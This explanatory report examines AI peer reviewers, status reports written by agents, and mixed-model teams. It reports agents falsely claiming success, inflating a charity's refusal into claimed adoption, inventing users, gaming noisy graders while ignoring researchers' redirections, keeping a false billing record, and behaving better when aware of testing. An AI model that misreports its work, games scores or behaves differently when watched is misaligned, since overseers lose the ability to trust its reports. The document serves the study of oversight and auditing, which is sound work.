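Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found reasons to doubt that several AI reviewers will catch what one misses. They studied 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, 21% of which a detector had classified as fully AI-generated. The reviews classified this way resembled one another more than the other reviews did, even when they were about different papers.

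The difference was small in the real reviews but much larger when the researchers had AI agents review 60 of the papers. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while human reviewers used no phrase of this kind for more than 1%. Such a generic question is unlikely to expose a mistake in a particular paper.

The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Reviewers should agree to some extent about which papers are strong, but if the AI reviewers agreed mainly because they recognized quality, their scores should have followed the human ones more closely. If all of their agreement came from shared errors, three AI reviewers would be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

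Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI scores predicted which papers the conference accepted. Human scores ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 82% of the time, and AI scores did so 71% of the time. This comparison favors the human reviewers because the conference based its decisions partly on their scores.

They then showed how easily an author can raise an AI reviewer's score. They gave a language model each paper with its AI review and asked it to rewrite the paper. Nobody checked the rewriting or ran a new experiment, yet scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. Many automated research systems already revise their papers in response to an AI review, so they may be inflating their scores in the same way without anyone intending it.

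AI reviewers may also fail to notice when a conclusion doesn't follow from the results. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2026) compared AI reviews of papers with and without a planted flaw in the reasoning. The flaws had no significant effect on the reviews.

A reviewer can also introduce errors. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research by AI, used AI and human reviewers and had an AI agent audit the code. The conference accepted 48 of 254 submissions, according to *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. One submission was *BadScientist*. In Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), the auditing agent correctly noted that the submission contained no experimental results and no code for calculating the published percentages. But it also wrongly claimed that GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini did not exist and listed this as a critical problem,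 apparently because it relied on what it had learned before their release. Copies of the same model would probably have agreed with this claim.

Newer models still do this. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a case from September 2026 in which a researcher was using Claude Fable 5 to help prepare and review a paper. The model presented accurate tables from the result files but also made three unfounded claims about the study's design. For instance, it misdescribed what one script was for and criticized a structure it had not checked. After the researcher noticed inconsistencies and went back to the source documents, the model admitted that it had made the claims up. A review with accurate numbers can therefore still be wrong about other parts of a study.

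### Two stable outcomes

Liu and colleagues model how authors and reviewers adapt to each other over time. Authors choose between exploratory research and work designed mainly to get accepted. Reviewers choose between checking a paper carefully and judging it by quick signs of quality, such as a familiar structure or a large table of results. Both groups gradually shift toward whichever option benefits them more.

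If most reviewers check carefully, exploratory work has a fair chance of recognition, so authors keep doing it. Reviewers then receive a manageable number of papers and have time to keep checking. If most reviewers judge quickly, authors benefit from writing papers that look right. These papers take little effort to produce, so reviewers get more of them and save more time by judging quickly. Both situations can be stable. In the second, an author who switches to exploratory research gets little reward for it, and a reviewer who switches to careful checking only gets more work.

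Suppose that authors prefer to write papers designed for acceptance once more than 40% of reviews are quick, and that reviewers prefer quick reviews once more than half of papers are designed that way. Both shares will fall toward zero if they start at 20% and rise toward 100% if they start at 80%. A campaign that cuts quick reviews from 80% to 60% will fail, because authors still have no reason to change. If it cuts them to 20% and keeps them there until most authors have stopped designing papers for acceptance, the improvement can last after the campaign ends.

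Liu and colleagues chose the model's numbers for illustration, so it doesn't predict that this will happen at any real conference. The bad outcome is possible only if quick reviews favor papers designed for acceptance and those papers add to the reviewers' workload. Agents don't get tired of careful reviewing, but the laboratory pays for their computing time, so it has a similar reason to prefer quick reviews. If it keeps the prompts and methods that get the best scores from its AI reviewers, it will also select for research that benefits from the reviewers' weaknesses, even if no agent is trying to exploit them.

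The model also suggests a remedy, which is to make claims easier to check. Careful reviewing would then take less effort, so a flood of papers would be less likely to lead to quick reviews.

### Errors that people miss

Human reviewers miss errors too, so it would be unfair to expect AI reviewers to catch everything. Nature (2026) reported on an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers accepted by three computer-science conferences. In 2025, 2.6% of the papers had at least one possibly invented reference, up from about 0.3% the year before. ACL found references to nonexistent work in more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference. Reviewers had missed these, though they had caught many others.

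Automated checks can help here. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues used their company's tool to find at least 100 invented references in papers that had passed review at another leading conference. But such tools can raise many false alarms. According to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*, GPT-5.2 caught about 78% of 467 fake references in published papers but also flagged 1,380 of 2,889 genuine ones, so only about one in five of its flags was correct.

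AI reviewers can also find substantive errors. At the AAAI 2026 conference, authors and reviewers received AI reviews alongside human ones. In a survey that Baumann and colleagues cite, participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points that nobody had considered. But participants also said the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Fabricated results may also leave traces in the manuscript. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) reports a method that identifies papers with AI-fabricated tables, with few false alarms, by looking for mismatches between a table's text and its numbers.

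Human reviewers disagree a good deal, even when they have the work records. For the FARS papers, Analemma recruited volunteers, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 papers, and gave them each paper's code, logs and data. The volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers. In 47 reviews, covering 39 papers (28% of the total), they reported an integrity problem, such as an invented reference or a result they could not verify.

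The 47 reports covered 39 papers, so at least 31 papers had a report from only one reviewer. About a third of all the papers had only one reviewer, but these papers received only 45 of the 282 reviews, so they probably account for fewer than ten of the 31. That leaves more than twenty papers where one reviewer reported a problem and at least one other did not. Either some reviewers missed real problems or others raised false alarms. In 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on whether to accept a paper in 23% of cases.

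These results don't give a miss rate for people to compare with the 86.2% for AI reviewers, because nobody knows how many flaws the papers contained. The two kinds of reviewer also aren't fully separate, since people reported using a language model in 74.5% of the FARS reviews, mostly to polish or summarize. The evidence does support using both, because people and AI reviewers seem to notice different things. Both do better when they can examine the work behind the manuscript.

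### A review procedure

A laboratory that wants agents to review other agents' research should first give the reviewers the records of the work and a list of every experiment run. With the list, reviewers can see if an agent ran fifty experiments and reported only one. Software should save these records automatically, because an agent that invents results may also invent an account of how it got them.

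Yang, Shi and colleagues tested this kind of review on 16 sets of code, logs and reports, seven of which had a known defect. A simple program, which cost almost nothing to run, first checked whether the numbers in the report also appeared in the logs and whether the code contained suspicious patterns, such as results typed in by hand. It blocked five of the seven defective reports, one of them for the wrong reason. It missed the faulty division described earlier and a conclusion that the data didn't support. It also blocked two of the nine sound reports.

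OpenAI's Codex, reviewing the same files, caught all seven defects and passed all nine sound reports in each of three attempts. Claude Sonnet missed the faulty division every time. Seven defects are too few to show that Codex would do as well elsewhere, since its true catch rate could be as low as 65%. The researchers also reclassified one report from defective to sound after an audit, and under the original label Codex would have missed one of eight defects. Still, the results suggest having a program match the numbers first and an agent read the code afterward. Using reviewers that run on different models may also help.

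Next, someone should rerun a random sample of the experiments from the raw data. If a tenth of the papers report results that the code doesn't produce, a sample of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one, and a sample of thirty has a 96% chance. One failure is a reason to check the whole batch. But a rerun can't replace reading the code, because the script with the faulty division would give the same wrong answer every time.

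An integrity concern should block acceptance until a person has looked into it. Jiang and colleagues recommend a similar rule, under which only a senior reviewer can override the concern. ICLR 2026 did something similar for invented references. According to Meiklejohn's *Science at LLM Speed*, software flagged suspicious references, senior reviewers checked them, and the conference leaders checked again before rejecting a paper.

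This rule works only if false alarms are rare enough for people to keep investigating the flags. Suppose that 28 of 100 papers have an integrity problem, as in the FARS reviews, and that the reviewer is as accurate as o3 was at spotting invented papers. It would flag 23 of the 28 flawed papers and 32 of the 72 sound ones. People would have to investigate 55 papers, and might soon start clearing them without looking. The laboratory can speed up these investigations by requiring each flag to name the file and line that contradict the paper. A person can then confirm or dismiss most flags in minutes, and the reviewer has to open the records before it can raise one.

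Finally, the laboratory should plant flaws in papers and count how many the reviewers catch. It should include several kinds, such as a changed number, a wrong denominator, an undisclosed cut in the data and a conclusion that doesn't follow, because a reviewer that is good at finding one kind may miss another. It can submit the same paper with and without the flaw, as Dycke and Gurevych did. A reviewer should get credit only if it names the flaw, since it might reject the paper for another reason.

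The altered papers must stay out of the workspace the other agents use, or the planted errors may end up in real research. If the AI reviewers miss most of the wrong denominators, a person should read the analysis code of any important paper, even if every reviewer has approved it.

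## Reading status reports written by agents

Someone who oversees many agents may base most decisions on status reports, which include progress messages, summaries of a day's work and entries in a tracking system. Agents write nearly all of these reports. People tend to read them faster than a research paper, which reviewers usually read looking for faults.

Reading the underlying work takes too long. At 96 actions an hour each, the AI Village's 27 agents would take about 20,700 actions in an eight-hour day. A person who spent five seconds on each would need almost 29 hours to read them all.

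### How reports go wrong

When Village agents condense their memories, they can keep a note such as "I verified before reporting" (an example from Kozobarich) but lose the details. An agent that reads the note the next day can't tell what it verified, or how. If it then reports the claim as verified, it is describing its memory accurately, but the claim may not have been checked properly.

An agent may also have checked something other than what the reader assumes. In October 2025, the Village agents were building web pages about government benefits. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), a timeline with a machine-written summary, includes a message from another agent about o3's test of the page for Brazil. That agent had found that the page still pointed to the wrong document, and suspected that o3 had tested only whether the page loaded, which a page can do even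 when it displays an error. An administrator later told the agents that they had spent a day verifying the same broken page.

Work can also look finished without achieving anything. Tekofsky reports that Claude Opus 4 hurried through a list of tasks, often writing descriptions of documents instead of doing the work. It also built a program whose buttons did nothing, gave up after testing it, and then reported success and claimed some features it had made up. Claude Sonnet 3.7 said it had programmed a controller for wheeled robots, although it had run no tests and had no robot.

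An agent's status report can mislead even if every line in it is true. When the agents raised money for Doctors Without Borders, they worried that people wouldn't trust a campaign run by AI. According to Kozobarich, they put more effort into letting donors verify where the money went than into finding donors. A list of their completed tasks would have looked impressive, but the manager of a fundraising campaign needs to know how much money came in.

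Agents sometimes underreport success, too. Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed software bugs for its own trouble pressing buttons, and it abandoned a game it was doing very well at because the screen wouldn't scroll, when there was nothing to scroll to. A manager who believed its report might have given up on a workable project.

### How a refusal became 100 million beneficiaries

The benefits pages were part of a project that began on October 20, 2025, when AI Digest asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool for checking which benefits a person qualifies for. It worked and covered six countries, but visitors needed a password. On October 28, the agents began emailing charities about it.

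Only one charity, Heifer International, gave them a real answer. Tekofsky reports that Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received separate refusals from different representatives. Kozobarich thinks that the reply was probably automated. Either way, Heifer had said no, and the agents then described its answer like this:

| Where the claim appeared | What it said about Heifer |
|---|---|
| Heifer's replies | It could not accept the request |
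| Sonnet 4.5's private reasoning | It declined, but had "read and reviewed our tool" |
| Sonnet 4.5's message to the other agents | It declined, but had "validated" the tool, which was "social proof" |
| Sonnet 4.5's later emails | It found the tool "valuable", and a senior director had tested it |
| Opus 4.1's later emails | It had validated the tool and was "deploying globally" |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's emails | It had fully adopted the tool |
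| An email from late in the campaign | Its teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries |

The rows are not strictly chronological because several agents were writing at once. The project ended on October 31, two days after the agents discussed Heifer's refusal.

The first change was small, with Sonnet 4.5 inferring from a polite reply that somebody had looked at the tool. The word "validated" then made this sound like a test, and other agents added the details a test would have had. Sonnet 4.5 told another charity that Heifer had measured how fast the tool loaded, but o3 had measured it. The email about 100 million people also included the claim that the tool had cut screening time by 90%.

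Opus 4.1 could have stopped this, because it had understood its own refusal correctly and its memory file contained both the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim about social proof. The file was part of every prompt, so the contradiction was in Opus's context each time it wrote an email. Tekofsky found no sign in Opus's reasoning that it had noticed the contradiction, and no sign that any of the agents had decided to lie.

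The agents also made things up when they had no false claim to start from. When they later promoted a word game, most of their first emails were accurate, but after five to ten emails they began to invent users, including teachers who supposedly played the game with their classes every day. Trying to persuade people seems to have been enough to cause this. In the Heifer case, sharing the claim gave the inventions a common theme. Somebody who compared emails from four agents would have found that all four mentioned Heifer's support, and might have taken that for confirmation.

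The emails did limited harm because the agents had also invented most of the addresses. Of about 300 emails in the two campaigns, only a few dozen reached a person. AI Digest has since told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

The project's official history still contains part of the error. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model as the agent that first misread the refusal, wrote the summary for AI Digest's timeline. The summary correctly describes a polite refusal, but adds that Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener". Tekofsky disputes this, because Heifer said in its replies only that it could not accept the request and that its selection process was complex. A manager who relied on the summary would not see the claim about 100 million beneficiaries, but would still believe the earlier claim that led to it.

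### Three research runs

Agents might report more soberly on research than on email campaigns, which reward exaggeration. In August 2026, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, a research organization, described three research projects it had given to groups of four to six Claude agents. A run typically lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions, each with a hypothesis and a result. A program scored every submission on a test the agents couldn't see, and a leaderboard showed the scores. The agents could read one another's findings.

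The team questioned agents in the middle of a run by copying an agent's conversation and putting questions to the copy, which left the original undisturbed. The questions included what the agent's current goal was, in its own words, and whether it would behave differently if there were no competition. A second model then rated, from 0 to 100, how closely the agent's stated goal and behavior matched what the researcher wanted.

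In the first run, the agents had to teach a model to link unrelated concepts, such as the color red, dogs and triangles, so that it could produce the others when given one. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused, but the questioning showed that one had dropped its own work to copy a competitor. Another had stopped using the public test and was tuning its method against the hidden one. A third had decided the hidden test was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-copies of the same method, hoping for a lucky score.

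When asked, the third agent explained this openly and said it would have stopped much earlier without the leaderboard. The team thought the cheating was too minor to spoil the run, but the researcher had missed all of it.

The second run went much better, by accident. The agents had to give a model a hidden behavior that would survive further training, and their first attempts already got top scores. Since they couldn't score any higher, they designed harder tests for themselves and eventually found a method that worked. The team repeated the run with one fewer agent, and much the same thing happened.

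People found it increasingly hard to follow what these agents were doing. Late in the run, one agent described a submission as "meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0", a label that makes sense only to someone who has read the earlier submissions. The work was sound, but the researchers had to check it, and the reports were little help.

The third run, the most open-ended, went badly. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions. Language models scored the drafts, and the same text could get 5.75 one time and 3.0 the next. The agents soon noticed this and began resubmitting identical drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed.

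The researchers tried three times to get them back to work:

- They told the agents to try new things. The agents made slightly larger edits, saw no improvement in their scores, and went back to resubmitting.
- They changed how the score was calculated. The agents worked out the new formula, ran their own copies of the judging process, concluded that it was still noisy, and went back to resubmitting.
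- They supplied a draft by a human researcher. The agents submitted it, saw that it scored poorly, and went back to resubmitting.

The agents followed their original instructions, which told them to maximize the score, over the later ones. The team also suspects that asking for a fixed conclusion encouraged cheating, since it may have suggested that accuracy didn't matter much. Agents running on a different Claude model behaved the same way when the team repeated the experiment without interventions.

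In that repeat, the researcher made the opposite mistake and dismissed the whole run. The questioning turned up some real work, including an agent that had started collecting data from a research forum after a restart. The team's explanation is that researchers with a firm impression of a run will ask an AI to search the logs for what they already expect to find.

Three runs chosen as illustrations can't show how often this happens. The team acknowledges that the questioning could also miss an agent that lied. The first run is the most worrying for a manager, because rising scores and a satisfied expert would normally be a reason to stop checking.

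### A record that contradicted its own explanation

Some status reports don't look like reports. If a billing system shows that a case is closed, a manager will probably treat this as a fact from the system, even if an agent entered it.

Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, a blog post by Rohit Krishnan, tests what happens to such entries. Krishnan simulated a repair company with email, chat, work orders and a billing system, and made five agents the heads of operations, finance, customer relations, engineering and compliance. An important customer, a medical firm, had an outage. The billing system timed the outage, and once it passed a certain length, the company was supposed to open a credit for the customer and a review.

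Evidence about the cause, which included a decision to hold an approval, arrived over several rounds. The finance agent wrote about "release timing" and left the decision out. The engineering agent worked from that note and described only the order of events. The operations agent read the engineering note and changed the work order's status to "monitoring". By the sixth round, the company's records all contained the same account of events, which omitted the cause.

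The billing system showed the clock as stopped, although the outage had run past the limit. The agents' own written reasons contradicted this entry. In the fifth round, all five agents had received decisive evidence of what had happened, but they left the record unchanged and wrote five more updates that agreed with it. Pressure from the company's leadership made no apparent difference. When Krishnan gave the same case to a single agent, it kept the record accurate.

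Krishnan had to try several set-ups before the agents produced a false record. The agents were careful when the case looked like an invitation to lie. When the instructions told them to read closely and correct outdated explanations, they did. The problem also did not appear when every agent could see the same lasting memo. The experiment therefore shows that well-behaved agents can produce a false record, but gives little indication of how often they would.

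The memo is an exception, because at the dishwasher maker the shared document spread the error. The difference may be in what the documents contained. A memo that records the cause of an outage reminds everyone of it, but the other agents have nothing to check a single condensed figure against.

Krishnan suggests giving one agent the job of keeping the company's records correct. A firm could also have ordinary software calculate the length of an outage from the original service tickets and alert a person if the result doesn't match the clock. That would catch this error without relying on any agent's account.

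### How often models falsely claim success

Developers publish some relevant figures in system cards, documents that describe their tests of a new model. In one that Bowkis and colleagues cited in May 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks 29% of the time.

Anthropic's card of June 9, 2026 describes an evaluation in which models had to summarize a coding session where tests had failed and some features were missing. According to Digital Applied (2026), which reports the card's results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

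This is a large improvement. Suppose a manager receives reports on 100 coding sessions, of which 20 failed, and that agents report the 80 successes correctly. With Sonnet 4.6, about 13 of the failures would also be reported as successes, so 14% of reported successes would be false. With Fable 5, about 1% would be false. Harder work raises this share because more sessions fail. If 40 sessions fail, about 3% of Fable 5's reported successes would be false.

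But the test gives the model all the information it needs to write an honest summary, whereas in the Heifer case Haiku 4.5 had only other agents' reports of what the charity had said. An agent with a perfect score on Anthropic's test could still pass on a false claim that it had received from another agent and believed.

Other faults also appear in real work. The same June card describes a review of 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's findings, including cases where the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

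Progress since June has been uneven. In its September 1 card, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models because it more often followed instructions to say things it knew were false. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes the next card, which reports that in biology exercises Mythos 5.2 was useful for reviewing literature but overestimated how new its ideas were and cited work of only superficial relevance. Counting false completion claims would miss both problems.

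An agent's explanation can also be convincing but false. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the tester peralice (2026) found almost no cheating by Fable 5.2 on most of a set of tests. The grading software had marked a few runs as cheating, but the model's explanations in those runs were so reasonable that the software seemed to be at fault. A closer look at the code showed that the model had misreported the numbers in it, and that the difference mattered.

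Fable 5.2 also cheated less on one task when told that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) cites a related figure from the November card. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, Anthropic's analysis linked a real choice by the model to its awareness of being tested. The card doesn't estimate how much this changed the results, so a published rate may not hold when a firm uses the model in its own work.

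In a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

### The case for agents' reports

Arcadia Impact's experience is a good argument against dismissing agents' reports and reading only the logs. Its researchers often got the wrong impression from the logs and corrected it by asking the agents. The agent whose strategy depended on lucky scores had not concealed this, and when somebody asked about its goal, it described exactly what it was doing and why.

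Some reports are also honest but may annoy a manager. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, warns that the model sometimes stops a long task early and ends with a list of what remains. The manager then at least knows what is left to do.

Reports are also the only practical way to decide which records to check, since nobody can read 20,700 actions. A person can read a one-page report that lists the five claims a decision depends on, then open the records for those five.

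The main weakness of asking an agent questions is that it can be candid only about what it has noticed. If someone had asked Opus 4.1 whether Heifer supported the tool, it might well have said yes, but a question about what Heifer's email said would have made it look at the refusal. Questions about records are more useful than questions about conclusions, though they may not be enough to reveal a slow change in the agents' goals.

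### From the report back to the work

A firm can require each important claim in a report to link to the record it came from, such as the original table, an email or the output of a test. A link to another agent's summary shouldn't count. Anthropic's *best practices* for its coding tool similarly recommend having the agent show the command it ran and what came back instead of just asserting success. Reading this evidence is faster than repeating the check. As with research papers, software should supply the records where possible.

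The report should also show who checked what. "Confirmed across research, pricing and review" told the dishwasher maker's manager nothing about whether anyone had opened the table. The same information could have looked like this:

| Claim | Original record | Who opened it | Open doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The market is worth €84 million a year | Trade association's table | Researcher only | The period is unclear |
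| The firm can win 5% of it | None | Nobody | This is an assumption |
| Revenue will be €4.2 million a year | Pricing sheet | Reviewer, who compared the figures | It depends on both claims above |

The manager now knows to open the table and look for the period. For this to work, an agent that copies a claim must also copy the doubt attached to it, but not the mark that shows someone checked it. Only an agent that has opened the record should be able to add that mark, and software can use the action logs to confirm that the agent opened it.

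Next, the manager can question the agents separately, using copies of their conversations as Arcadia Impact did. The manager could ask "Which source did you open yourself?" and "What in this report are you least sure of?" It is best to do this before the agents condense their memories, while they still have the details. If the researcher mentions the unclear period and the lead doesn't, the manager has found where the doubt was lost. Matching answers prove less, because the agents may all have read the same document.

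Anthropic also suggests having a fresh agent try to refute the report. That agent should start from the original records, or it will be in the same position as the reviewer who found that three documents matched.

### How many reports to audit

These steps will still miss some false reports, so a person should also audit a random sample, tracing each important claim to its source. The sample should be random because people who choose where to look tend to confirm what they already think, as Arcadia Impact found.

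If 2% of reports are seriously false, an auditor who checks 100 reports at random has a chance of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, of picking at least one false report. If the auditor recognizes only half of the false reports they check, each audit has a 1% chance of catching one, and the chance of catching at least one in 100 audits falls to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Number of audits | Auditor recognizes every false report | Auditor recognizes half |
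|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45% | 26% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 95% |

At 15 minutes each, 100 audits take 25 hours. A firm that wants a 95% chance of finding at least one false report needs about 150 audits with a perfect auditor and about 300 with one that misses half. Training the auditor or making the records easier to follow may be cheaper than doubling the number of audits.

An audit that finds no false reports is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. If 3% of reports were false, a perfect auditor would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in a sample of 100. An auditor who recognizes only half of false reports would have the same chance if 6% were false. A manager who hears that audits of 100 reports found no problems can therefore rule out a very high rate of false reports, but not a rate of 2%.

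Error reinforcement affects which reports an auditor should sample, because agents that share a false belief produce false reports in clusters. If 50 projects produce 20 reports each, and all 20 reports from one project repeat the same false claim, then 2% of all reports are false. An auditor who reads every report from five randomly chosen projects reads 100 reports but has only a 10% chance of choosing the bad project. Picking 100 reports at random from all 1,000 raises the chance of finding a false report to 88%. Reading two reports from each project is certain to find one, provided the auditor recognizes it.

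The firm should tell every agent that any report may be audited. If it warns only the agents it is about to audit, and an agent behaves better when it knows that someone is watching, as Fable 5.2 did, the audited reports will be better than the rest. Telling every agent might also improve the reports.

Random audits help a manager estimate how far to trust the reports in general. They do little to protect any one decision, because an auditor who reads 100 of 1,000 reports has a 90% chance of missing the one behind that decision. Before committing €2 million a year to a repair service, the manager should open the table, even if the audits have found no problems.

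When an audit finds a false claim, somebody has to find and correct every report, shared file and memory that used it. Links between claims and records make this search much easier. If the agents had linked their emails to Heifer's reply, anyone who read it would have had reason to doubt every later claim about the charity.

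## Choosing the team: different models and assigned dissenters

Audits find shared errors only after the agents have made them. A firm can also try to choose a team that is less likely to make or accept the same mistake. It could run its agents on models from different developers (a mixed-model team) or give one or more agents a standing instruction to challenge the group's view (assigned dissent). Both can help, but models from different developers share many errors, and an assigned dissenter can talk a team out of a correct answer.

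### How alike copies are

Copies of one model tend to make the same choices even when they have almost unlimited freedom. Besides the 18 of 30 agents that gave their code branches the same name, Anthropic saw agents in several runs of a fiction workshop call their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had set a subject. When another group had to build something impressive, over half chose a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

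Identical choices can also overload a system. In another experiment, agents shared a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly set up programs that checked the system 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different instructions and histories. Its own research agents had different histories too, yet 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy used the same technique.

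Agents with similar habits don't necessarily make similar errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors directly. Ten copies of a small Llama model bet in a simulated market on questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten agents worth about 1.4 independent ones. The market was right 67.6% of the time, about the same as a single agent (70.2%), and markets with 20 or 40 agents did no better.

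Much of the similarity seems to come from a late stage of training, when developers teach a model to give the kinds of answers that raters prefer. In one large model, this stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75, but it also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, a gain few firms would want to give up. Making the agents' word choices more random lowered the correlation to 0.21 at one setting, but accuracy at that setting dropped to 62%.

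### What a second vendor adds

Begin and colleagues also compared four small models from different developers. The average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. With these averages, the formula for the effective number of agents gives the following values.

| Team | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|
| Ten copies of one model | 1.4 |
| One agent on each of two models | 1.4 |
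| Five agents on each of two models | 1.7 |
| One agent on each of four models | 1.8 |
| Ten agents on ten different models | 2.2 |

Two agents on different models are worth as much as ten copies of one. Begin and colleagues report about 2.3 for a mix of just two models, Llama and Qwen2.5, so the table may understate what a well-chosen second model adds. But all of these models were much smaller than those a firm would normally use, and errors may look more alike on questions about misconceptions than on other work.

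Better models may have more errors in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choices.

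On the first leaderboard, accuracy affected how often models agreed when both were wrong more than having the same developer did. The researchers' estimates imply that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same answer to about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. Having the same developer added about 2 percentage points. On the second leaderboard, a shared developer or a shared underlying design mattered more, each adding about 7 points. Choosing different brands doesn't guarantee different models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

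*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. A majority vote of 15 models from 12 developers was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models' answers were grouped by ability rather than by developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

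The vote scored higher than 11 of the 15 models and well above their average of 74.6%, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting doesn't help. The vote lost to the four best models partly because every model had the same number of votes, including the eleven weaker ones. A firm that knows which model is best for its work should probably use that model, but otherwise it could still benefit from a vote.

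At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Each question had four options, so at least one of 15 agents guessing at random would be right 1 − 0.75^15, or 98.7%, of the time. The 98.4% figure therefore doesn't show that the group nearly always knew the answer, or that a better way of combining the models' answers could produce many more correct ones.

A model from a second vendor is more useful for finding errors than for outvoting them. Suppose two agents answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each gets 100 wrong. If they run on the same model and their errors have a correlation of 0.68, they will share about 71 of those mistakes. If they run on different models and the correlation is 0.40, they will share about 46. A person who checks every question on which the agents disagree would then find 54 of the first agent's mistakes instead of 29, but would still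 miss the 46 that both agents made. The person would also have to check 108 questions instead of 58, half of them because of the second agent's mistakes.

The second model should also be about as good as the first. Kim and colleagues found that when a model judges others by comparing their answers with its own, it overrates less accurate models, especially those from the same developer, because it marks shared wrong answers as correct. It also underrates more accurate models, because it marks their right answers as wrong when its own are mistaken. A weak reviewer from a second vendor would therefore raise many false alarms about a strong agent's work.

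Different models may gain little from talking to one another. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) had agents running on Qwen and Llama models debate test questions. On one set of 1,000 questions, a team of two Qwen agents and one Llama agent scored 73.0%, compared with 72.1% for three Qwen agents. On another set, a mixed pair scored 81.0%, while same-model pairs scored 83.6% to 83.7%.

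### Assigned and genuine dissent

The case for assigned dissent comes largely from research on people. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants said which of three lines matched a fourth after hearing a group of actors unanimously give an obviously wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that participants went along with the group on about 32% of these trials. When one actor gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%.

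Asch's participants thought their ally really saw the lines differently, whereas a devil's advocate argues against the group because someone asked them to. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared devil's advocates with genuine dissenters in 2001 and found that genuine dissenters led groups to more and better ideas. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research suggesting that this is because people struggle to argue for things they don't believe, which makes their objections less persuasive or more superficial.

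An AI agent may not find the role awkward, but its objections have a similar weakness. If the dishwasher maker tells an agent to dispute every figure, the agent will dispute €84 million and would have disputed €16.8 million too. The manager learns nothing from the objection itself and has to read the agent's reasons. An objection such as "The table covers five years" would be valuable whoever wrote it. But if a second researcher works alone and arrives at €16.8 million, the disagreement is itself evidence that one of the two researchers made a mistake.

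Agents also play some roles more faithfully than others. In *When Roles Fail* (2026), agents had to defend or criticize political statements after receiving facts about them. A single contradicting fact could make a defender drop its role or argue the opposite side, while critics were more likely to keep criticizing. A firm can therefore expect an assigned critic to raise objections, but the critic may keep objecting when the work is correct.

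### When one agent is right and the others are wrong

Soffer and colleagues tested whether an ally helps a language model as it helped Asch's participants. They used 12 open-weight models and, for each model, counted only the questions it had answered correctly alone. The model then saw each question again with scripted answers from seven other participants. All seven gave the same wrong answer, except in the ally condition, where one of them gave the right answer.

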